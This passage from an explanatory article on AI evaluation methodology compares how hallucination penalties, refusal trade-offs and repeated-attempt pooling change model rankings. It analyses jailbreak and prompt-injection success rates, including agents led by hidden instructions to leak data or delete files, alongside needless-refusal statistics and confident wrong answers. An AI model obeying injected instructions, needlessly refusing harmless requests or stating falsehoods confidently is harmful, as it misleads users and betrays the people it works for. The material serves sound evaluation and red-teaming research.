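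A user who has just received an answer needs a different error rate, calculated only over the questions to which the model gave a definite answer. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers at the high setting are wrong, 13% of Fable's and 21% of Opus 5.5's. A model can do well on this measure too by answering only the few questions it is sure of.

A low hallucination rate can mean little by itself, as very small models show. In a September leaderboard on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, but its net score would be negative if it got fewer than about 7% of the questions right. OpenAI uses the example of a question in Māori to explain why small models can do well on this measure. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how confident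 to be in its answer.

Artificial Analysis also combines accuracy and the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests. According to its description of its methods, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so together they are worth 15 points out of 100. Argon earns about 9.6 of these points and Opus 5.5 earns about 9.0, although Opus has the higher net score. Fable and Carbon earn almost the same number, even though their net scores differ by 13 points. A model that refused every question would earn 5 of the 15 points, because it would never hallucinate.

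These figures aren't comparable with those from the original test. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and those it had published. It also added new questions and corrected flawed ones. When it launched the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that net scores fell by 2 points on average. Argon's net score rose. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a net score of 42 and a hallucination rate of 15% on the original questions, compared with 46 and 4% on v1.1. Removing questions that a model gets right can't change its hallucination rate, so the drop in Argon's rate must come from the other changes to the test, or from a change in the model or the grading.

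### What a wrong answer should cost

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is harsh and suggest that a future version could subtract half a point instead. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. No tested model came close to refusing every question, since each attempted at least 42% of them.

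The research paper behind OpenAI's post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a way to choose the penalty. The evaluator sets a confidence target, t, and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). A model whose answer has probability q of being right can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

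points from answering. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so the best strategy is to follow the instruction. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in the net score. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest corresponds to a target of 33%.

For any two models, it is possible to find the penalty at which they change places. Each model's score is its accuracy minus the penalty times its errors over all questions. If one model is more accurate but also makes more errors, the two scores are equal when

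penalty = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in errors over all questions

Below this penalty the more accurate model leads, and above it the more cautious one does.

| More accurate model | More cautious model | Penalty at which they change places | Confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.04 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 0.6 | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | 53% |
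| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2.8 | 74% |

The first row uses SimpleQA, the third uses the original AA-Omniscience questions, and the other two use v1.1. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%.

o4-mini comes out ahead only if a wrong answer costs less than a twenty-fifth of what a right one earns, and it is hard to think of a use where that would be true. The choice between GPT-6 Astra and Argon is much closer. Their net scores were 43 and 42, and a penalty only slightly above 1 would have reversed them. Opus 5.5 trails Carbon by 6 points at a penalty of 1 but would narrowly lead at a penalty of one half.

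Fable 5.2 scores higher than Carbon until the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly three times the credit for a right one. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossover could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.3 times. Someone who checks every answer before using it has reason to prefer Fable. A pharmacist who would act on the answer might set the target at 90% or higher, which would put Carbon first.

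These changeover points come only from rescoring answers that the models had already given. Kalai and colleagues want the evaluator to state the target in the question, whereas the AA-Omniscience instructions say that abstaining is better than being wrong but not by how much. If Fable were told that each error would lose it 9 points, it might abstain more often and keep its lead. Checking this would require a new test, and the result would depend on how well each model can estimate its own confidence.

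The value of an abstention is also debatable. Zero is reasonable if the user is left with nothing, but many systems can search for the answer when the model doesn't know it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit such a system, because its abstentions show when to use a tool. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. If partial answers count as abstentions and each abstention is worth about half a right answer, Carbon would match Fable's score even at a penalty of 1. A search tool would give abstentions that value if it found the answer about half the time and otherwise returned nothing.

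OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of this kind won't change how developers train models as long as the main leaderboards reward accuracy alone. It wants the widely used tests themselves to penalize confident errors. But no single penalty is right for a general-purpose model. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by publishing accuracy and the share of all questions answered wrongly as separate figures, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

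### Harmful requests and needless refusals

Tests of harmful requests have a similar but more extreme problem, because refusing a harmful request is the right response, whereas abstaining on a factual question is at best neutral. If every prompt in the test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and the results don't distinguish it from a model with good judgement.

The remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The evaluator can then report both harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and needless refusal, the share of harmless requests it turns down. Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

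| | Harmful compliance | Needless refusal | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Strict model | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Lenient model | 4% | 5% | 4.5% |

If only harmful compliance counts, the model that refuses everything is safest and the lenient model is least safe. Averaging the rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal reverses the order. The average treats the two errors as equally bad and gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, and neither assumption is likely to match real use.

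Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The lenient model helps with 4 harmful requests and refuses 495 harmless ones. The strict model helps with 2 and refuses 2,970. Choosing the strict model prevents two harmful answers but adds 2,475 needless refusals, or roughly 1,240 for each harmful answer prevented. If half of the requests were harmful, it would add only 12.5 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

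Refusing 1,240 harmless requests to stop one clumsy phishing email is probably a bad trade, but the same number of refusals is easy to accept if the harmful answer would help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator who wants one overall score should therefore at least weight harmful requests by type of harm. The harmful compliance rate alone is still the right figure for someone who needs to know how much dangerous help a model gives, but it doesn't show whether a model with a low rate can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or refuses both.

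Some tests of AI agents combine both concerns in one score. AutomationBench-AA, another of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives agents 657 office tasks in simulated business software. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. For instance, an agent might have to email a list of customers without contacting anyone who has unsubscribed. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for that task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

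An agent that refuses every task breaks no guardrails, but it scores zero because it completes no objectives. An agent that breaks a guardrail on every task also scores zero. An agent that has not yet completed any of a task's objectives therefore has no credit to lose by trying an action that may be forbidden, while one that has completed half of them risks losing the credit for that half. Argon led the test in October with 78%, and the missing 22% could reflect unfinished tasks, broken guardrails or both. A buyer worried about damage would also need to know the share of tasks in which the agent broke a guardrail.

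## Pooling repeated attempts at the same prompt

An evaluator who sends each prompt several times needs a rule for pooling the verdicts. The one-shot rate averages over single attempts. The any-of-k rate extends the any-of-10 rate described earlier to k attempts, and it can count either errors or successes.

The all-of-k success rate is the share of prompts on which all k attempts succeed. The any-of-k error rate is the share on which at least one attempt fails, so the two rates always add up to 100%. For example, a model that gets all ten attempts right on 90% of prompts makes at least one error on the other 10%.

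Papers on AI capabilities usually write "pass@k" for the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the rate at which all k succeed. Red-teaming papers often write "Top-1", but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use that term for different pooling rules.

### How errors add up over attempts

Suppose a model has the same chance p of an error each time it receives a certain prompt, and the evaluator starts a fresh conversation for every attempt, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one error in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the formula for a response with n claims, with attempts in place of claims. Since p differs from prompt to prompt, the score for the whole test is an average:

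any-of-k error rate = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. Averaging p first and applying the formula once gives a different answer and can change which model ranks first.

For example, Model A fails 4% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, so its one-shot failure rate is 5%.

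| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 87% | 10% |

A is safer than B on a single attempt but less safe from the second attempt on. By the fiftieth attempt, A has failed at least once on 87% of the prompts. B's rate stops rising at 10% because all its later failures are on prompts it has already failed, while A keeps failing on new ones.

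If B failed 5% of the time on every prompt, its any-of-50 rate would be 92%, the highest possible with a one-shot average of 5%. The lowest possible is 5%, which happens when B always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Any variation between prompts lowers the rate below that maximum, because a prompt's any-of-k rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises steeply when its one-shot failure rate p is small and then flattens out. Raising p from 0% to 5% on one prompt adds far more to the any-of-50 rate than raising it from 50% to 55% on another.

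With two attempts, the effect of unevenness has an exact size. If m is the average of p over all prompts and v is its variance (the average squared distance from m), then

any-of-2 error rate = 2m − m² − v

A has no variance, so its rate over two attempts is 0.08 − 0.0016, or 7.84%. B has a variance of 0.0225, which lowers its two-attempt rate from 9.75% to 7.5%. An evaluator who tries each prompt only once can estimate the mean m but not the variance v, and so can't tell how a model would do over two or more attempts.

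An evaluator who has made n attempts at every prompt can calculate the rate for any smaller k without new tests. If x of the n attempts at a prompt failed, the chance that k of them chosen at random include a failure is

1 − C(n − x, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six attempts and one failure, for instance, a random four include the failure two-thirds of the time. Averaging over the prompts gives the any-of-k rate. This requires the number of failures for each prompt, which most published results leave out.

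Extrapolating beyond the n attempts sampled is riskier. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at a prompt, there is about a 13% chance that 200 attempts will include no failures, and the prompt would then look perfectly safe. Over 1,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail at least once.

### An any-of-392 rate against a one-shot rate

Researchers have sometimes compared attack success rates that were calculated with different values of k. Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two ways of getting Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly released model from Meta, to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

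For the older method, they had generated one response to each prompt, so the 31% is a one-shot rate. For their own, they had generated 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted that one. The result is close to an any-of-392 rate. (Letting the judge itself pick the response would have raised the rate only modestly, according to experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues.)

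With 392 attempts per prompt, an attack that rarely works can look very strong. If it works 1% of the time on a prompt, that prompt will count as a success 98% of the time. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance, a one-shot rate of 0.6% would be enough to reach 89%. The two published figures therefore don't show which method works better on one attempt or on 392. The older method builds up its attack on each prompt in 500 steps. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the intermediate versions and counting a prompt as a success if any of them works.

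They also reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, using the same 100 prompts. This time they drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed only at the highest levels of randomness. The any-of-49 rate rose with randomness.

The success rates on individual prompts explain how both can be true. With little randomness, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so the 48 extra attempts add little to the first. As Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness, the chance of success fell on many prompts, but more of the prompts that had practically no chance gained a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not over 49 attempts, because even a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least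 one success.

This affects the ranking of models as well as attacks. If a company ran the same model at two of these settings, both would look equally safe in a one-shot test, but the setting with less randomness would look safer in an any-of-49 test.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 attempts per prompt. Their baseline was a single attempt with the unaltered prompt, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered prompts 50 times each, with randomness set high, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Much of the methods' apparent effectiveness could therefore have come from the number of attempts.

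The useful comparison is with the baseline, because the same model went from failing on 31% of the prompts to failing on most of them, on the same requests. The five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little because the figures come from different judges. The 83% also doesn't measure danger, because some of the 160 prompts ask for nothing that a usage policy would forbid.

### Prompt injection at 1, 15 and 200 attempts

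In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user. Attackers can often try more than once, and some developers now report success rates for several values of k, the number of attempts.

Anthropic pools repeated attempts at the same prompt in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an agent could be led into an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data or deleting files. Its 1,130 attacks had already worked well across several models.

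Two publications report results for older Claude models over larger numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 and 200 attempts, in a test where the agent used a graphical interface and had no added safeguards.

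The table compares each observed rate with the rate expected if every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario. The rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from different tests, so only the first three rows can be used to rank models.

| Model | Success rate at 1 attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Rate at k if the chance were equal everywhere | Observed rate at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
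| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

All the observed rates are below the equal-chance figures, as expected if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the observed rate is about half the equal-chance figure. Its two results would fit a simple pattern in which attackers have a 14% chance per attempt in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. In reality, the chance of success no doubt varies more gradually across scenarios.

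The one-shot rate alone can't reliably predict the rate over repeated attempts. The equal-chance figure is 38% for both Opus 4.5 at 10 attempts and Sol at 15, but the observed rates are 33.6% and 20.0%, respectively. For Opus 4.5, the equal-chance figure is about 5 points too high at 10 attempts and 36 points too high at 100.

Under the equal-chance calculation, attacks on Opus 4.6 would succeed in essentially every scenario within 200 attempts. The observed rate was 78.6%, which equals 11 out of 14 scenarios, and the computer-use test in Anthropic's later card has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios, while attempts in the other 11 succeeded about 23% of the time on average. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, or 8 out of 14. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so for Opus 4.6 the kind of task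 made more difference than the number of attempts.

On the IPI benchmark, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol rank in the same order at 1 and 15 attempts, but Sol goes from about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at 1 attempt to about 10 times as vulnerable at 15. Opus 5's single-attempt rate is so low that rounding could put the first ratio anywhere from 12 to 21. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this particular difference shouldn't have favoured Claude.

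The three versions of GPT-5.6 rank in opposite orders in two sets of tests. At 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own averages per attempt for attacks of this type as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. But OpenAI used different attacks and environments, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the number of attempts. One-shot rates for Terra and Luna on the IPI benchmark would settle whether it does.

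### Pairs that change places on the same attempts

The Opus 5 card does contain two strict rank reversals. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic used attackers that refine their methods against the test scenarios. It reported the share of attempts that succeeded and, from the same attempts, the number of scenarios with at least one success. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and 10 in the browser test.

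| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Computer use, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.75% | 9 of 14 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.82% | 7 of 14 |
| Browser, no safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

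(The models used extended thinking in the coding and browser rows and not in the computer-use rows.)

In the coding test, Sonnet 5 looks safer per attempt and Opus 5 looks safer per scenario. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.8 looks safer per attempt and Sonnet 5 per scenario. These gaps are too small to be good evidence of a real difference between the models. In the coding test, Opus 5's 0.18% is about 14 successes in 8,000 attempts and Sonnet 5's 0.09% is about 7, and their per-scenario results differ by one scenario. The computer-use rates differ by about two successes in 2,800 attempts. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic dismisses a difference of one success in 2,800 as noise.

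The browser results show a larger effect of pooling, although the order stays the same. Opus 5 is four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 per attempt, but only 1.2 times as vulnerable per scenario. This is because Opus 5's roughly 48 failures fall in 11 scenarios, an average of more than four out of ten attempts in each, while Sonnet 5's 12 failures are spread over 9 scenarios.

Even one model's results can look very different when scored by attempt and by scenario. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in the coding test and 0.54% in the computer-use test. Those successes came from 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, or about a third, but only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The two settings are therefore about equally risky by attempt, while coding is more than four times as risky by scenario. With only 14 scenarios, the computer-use figure is very uncertain.

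### All-of-4 on easy questions

The same choice arises when a test counts correct answers instead of failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November, measures reliability on easy tasks rather than safety, so a model could get a perfect score and still help with every harmful request it received.

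Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues also report an any-of-4 rate for families, for which one success is enough.

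The any-of-4 rate barely separates the models. The top five all score 100%, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve all score at least 99.3%, equivalent to missing one family out of 136. The same five range from 80.5% to 92.4% on the all-of-4 rate. The model with the lowest all-of-4 rate in the exam, 18.6%, still has an any-of-4 rate of at least 98.5%.

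| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | second |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | third |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% |

The top three models rank in the same order on one attempt and on the all-of-4 rate, but pooling makes the models look further apart. The top five are within about two points of one another on a single attempt and 12 points apart when all 16 answers have to be right. Some of that spread is due to chance. With 136 families, the margin of error on Astra's 92.4% is about 4.5 points either way.

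Astra's errors are also concentrated in a few families. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only 70% of families. It does so in 92.4%, and in the families where it loses credit, it gets an average of about 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong. This concentration helps Astra's score, just as it held GPT-5.6 Sol's injection rate down to 20.0%.

Concentrated errors also help show what kind of weakness a model has. A model that makes random mistakes on easy questions is hard to improve by training on particular skills. The failures in this exam had a clearer pattern, with errors of visual perception making up about 73% of the wrong answers across all models. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%.

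The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have affected the ranking. An original question qualified only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam may therefore contain more questions that Gemini and Claude get wrong than questions that GPT gets wrong. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, that would help the two OpenAI models that lead the table. Google DeepMind had no obvious reason to want this outcome, but it could have happened unintentionally.

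The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, even though an original question stayed in the exam only if at least three out of four of them answered it correctly. A person with that average would do worse than Astra on one attempt. Whether people would also do worse on 16 attempts depends on whether they repeat the same mistakes, which one attempt per person can't show.

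### When the attacker can adapt

The formula for k attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed, so the success rate over many attempts can be higher than the first attempt would suggest. Researchers test for this by letting an attacker converse with the model and change approach between messages.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran tests of this kind on 15 models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks through conversations in total, or roughly 466 per model. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits commercially from evidence that models are unsafe without outside protection.

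| Model | Success rate of single prompts | Success rate of conversation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | above 7.89% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same attack success rate on single prompts, but attacks through conversation succeed more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models in conversations, at 7.89%. Its rate on single prompts is higher, as it is for the two other Nova models in the study. Nova 2 Lite therefore ranks behind both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on single prompts but ahead of both in conversations.

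Conley and Chang are comparing two tests, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. This differs from the reversal between Models A and B, because the conversation rate is not equivalent to an any-of-k rate with a large k. More attempts at the same prompt can only raise an any-of-k rate or leave it unchanged, since a success on the first attempt still counts however many follow. Nova Lite's rate fell by nearly 35 points, which is possible only if the prompts, the attackers or the definition of success changed, and here at least the first two did.

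A model could miss harmful intent in a single disguised request but recognise it in a long conversation, where the attacker has revealed more of it. Another could refuse nearly all blunt requests but miss the purpose of one that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. The overall rates don't show which of these explains the Nova and GPT results.

Nova 2 Lite's first place in conversations is also less certain than it looks. With around 466 attacks on each model, its lead of 3.3 percentage points over Opus 4.5 could arise by chance even if all the attacks were independent, and they weren't, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. Conley and Chang warn that the order could change if they repeated the tests. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68%, however, is far too large to be chance.

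A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation rate 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off. That gap is much larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and a buyer comparing models by name alone would miss it.

### Choosing the number of attempts

The one-shot rate is the right measure for estimating the total number of errors. A service that receives 1,000 requests similar to the test prompts should expect about 40 errors from Model A and 50 from Model B, regardless of how the errors are spread across the prompts.

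The any-of-k rate is better when one success gives an attacker everything they want. A stolen password file is just as useful whether the agent leaked it on the first attempt or the fortieth. Choosing k is difficult. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. But an attacker who plants one instruction on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents at once, which gives the attacker thousands of attempts even though each user's agent encounters the instruction only once.

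When many agents read the same page containing a prompt injection, users and the company running the agents need different rates. An individual user wants to know the chance that the attack will succeed against their own agent, which is close to a one-shot rate. The company needs to know whether it will succeed against any of them. If the attacks were as strong as those in the benchmark, even Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt would mean about two successes for every thousand agents that read the page.

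The all-of-k rate suits automated work that repeats the same task. If a business runs 100 different jobs once a day for 50 days, and each job is as reliable as a test prompt, about 13 jobs would run without an error for all 50 days under Model A, compared with 90 under Model B. Model B's other 10 jobs would fail about every other day, so the staff would probably notice within the first week and could assign those jobs to a person. Model A's errors would be much harder to plan around because they would occur in nearly every job, on average once in 25 days.

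Concentrated failures are easier to find and fix, but also easier to exploit. Someone who wants a response to one of Model B's weak prompts needs two attempts on average, compared with 25 against Model A. If those prompts include the most dangerous requests, B's any-of-50 rate of 10% is no reason to prefer it. Neither rate reflects how much harm each prompt could do, so an evaluator has to check which prompts failed before concluding that the model with the lower rate is safer.

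## Turning token scores into one score per response

A token-level detector only scores individual tokens, so an evaluator has to pool these scores before deciding whether the response contains an error. When an evaluator pools repeated attempts, by contrast, each attempt already has a verdict.

A trained detector gives each token an error score, where a high score means the token is probably false. Another method, which needs fewer resources, uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens as it wrote them, because models tend to be less confident when they are making something up. Here a low probability suggests an error, so taking the lowest probability in a response is like taking the highest error score.

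### Four pooling rules on the same scores

For a response with T tokens and error scores s₁ to s_T, the simplest rules are:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + … + s_T) ÷ T

maximum = the largest of s₁ to s_T

worst span = the highest average over any w neighbouring tokens

Perplexity, an old measure of how surprising a text is to a model, applies a geometric mean to the probabilities p₁ to p_T:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T)

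This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities (the T-th root of their product). A very low probability lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers the arithmetic mean.

Suppose a 200-token response contains a false span of 4 tokens that each score 0.9, while the other 196 tokens each score 0.05. Its mean score is (4 × 0.9 + 196 × 0.05) ÷ 200, or 0.067. A correct response in which every token scores 0.10 has a mean of 0.10, so ranking by the mean makes the correct response look more suspicious. Ranking by the maximum gives the right order, because the highest token score is 0.90 in the response with the false span and 0.10 in the correct one.

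The mean fails here because the accurate text dilutes the false span. If the false response had fewer than 68 tokens, the same span would lift its mean above 0.10. Perplexity also gets the order wrong, but only just. If each token's probability is one minus its error score, the false response has a perplexity of 1.10 and the correct one has 1.11. Perplexity would get the order right if the four false tokens had probabilities below about 0.06 instead of 0.1.

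The maximum has the opposite fault, because a single odd token can determine the response's score. In the table below, the third response is correct but contains a rare surname that scores 0.95, while its other tokens score 0.05.

| Response (200 tokens) | Mean | Maximum | Worst 4-token span | Mean of the top 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False span of 4 tokens | 0.067 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
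| Correct, 0.10 throughout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct, one odd token | 0.055 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.095 |

Only the last two columns put the false response first.

The maximum token score also rises with response length. If each correct token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a stray high score, 18% of correct 200-token responses will contain at least one, and so will 63% of correct 1,000-token responses. Length affects a worst-span rule less, because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together, but a longer response still has more spans where this can happen.

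If the scores were accurate probabilities, their sum would be the expected number of false tokens, 13.4 for the false response and 20 for the one at 0.10 throughout. The mean would then correctly rank the second response as worse. But a steady score of 0.10 may only reflect an unfamiliar topic or an unusual style, in which case the sum overestimates the number of false tokens.

### Lowest Span Confidence

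*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied the worst-span idea to a model's own probabilities. The method joins tokens into words and averages the probabilities within each word. It then averages these values for each pair of neighbouring words and uses the lowest pair average as the response's score.

In one of their examples, a model wrote "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although according to its source passages, India opposed American involvement. Scoring the response by its lowest pair, "opposed Indian", put it at the 99.9th percentile of risk, whereas perplexity put it at the 39.5th.

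In the main test, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Lowest Span Confidence had an average AUROC of 79.9, where guessing scores 50. That was 17.8 points above perplexity and 4.7 above the minimum token probability. For these results, an answer was correct if its meaning was close enough to a reference answer. When correctness was based on word overlap instead, the margins were 14.8 and 3.9 points.

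The lead over perplexity varies a lot between datasets, averaging about 3 points on TriviaQA and about 30 on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. Perplexity averages 47 on CoQA, slightly worse than guessing.

Qiao and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people have marked the hallucinated spans. The 899 responses in this test answer questions, summarise articles or turn data into prose, and 411 of them contain a hallucination. Lowest Span Confidence scored 58.7, perplexity 47.3 and the minimum token probability 42.8. Lowest Span Confidence is therefore still a weak detector, and the other two tend to give clean responses higher risk scores than hallucinated ones.

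When Qiao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic mean of each word pair with a geometric mean, the AUROC on RAGTruth fell by 20.4 points, to 38.3. On the short questions, the same change moved the average AUROC by about 0.2 points or less.

Arithmetic and geometric means of word probabilities can disagree about which text is more suspicious. Suppose one pair of words has probabilities 0.001 and 0.95, and another has 0.2 and 0.2. The arithmetic means are 0.48 and 0.20, so the second pair, with two doubtful words, looks more suspicious. The geometric means are 0.03 and 0.20, so the first pair, with one very unlikely word, looks more suspicious. The geometric mean therefore behaves much like taking the lowest word probability, and long responses have many chances to include one very unlikely word.

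The best span width also depends on the kind of response:

| Lowest average over | AUROC on short questions | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 80.7 | 37.5 |
| 2 words (Lowest Span Confidence) | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| 3 words | 78.1 | 59.9 |
| 4 words | 76.4 | 60.7 |
| 5 words | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| A whole sentence | 68.7 | 67.1 |

The two columns rank the six rules in opposite orders. In a short answer, the error may be a single wrong name, which averaging over many words hides. In a long response, a narrow span is more likely to pick out something unusual but harmless. For the same reason, it matters that the averaged words are next to each other. Averaging the two least confident words anywhere in the response gives 82.0 on the short questions but only 43.7 on RAGTruth.

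Even within RAGTruth, no single width is best for every type of response. Word pairs score higher than whole sentences on question-answering responses (62.4 to 53.7), but whole sentences score higher on responses that turn data into prose (60.4 to 48.7).

Qiao and colleagues also paired hallucinated responses with clean ones of similar length, for the same task and the same scoring model. Lowest Span Confidence gave the hallucinated response the higher risk in 52.3% of these pairs, where chance would give 50%. Differences between tasks, models or response lengths, rather than an ability to spot errors, could account for much of the gap between this result and the 58.7.

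On the short questions, at 80% recall, the one-word minimum wrongly flags 25% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 77% in the longest. Using word pairs narrows that gap only a little, to 30% and 71%. Perplexity has almost no length bias, but it wrongly flags more than half of the correct answers in both quarters (57% in the shortest and 54% in the longest).

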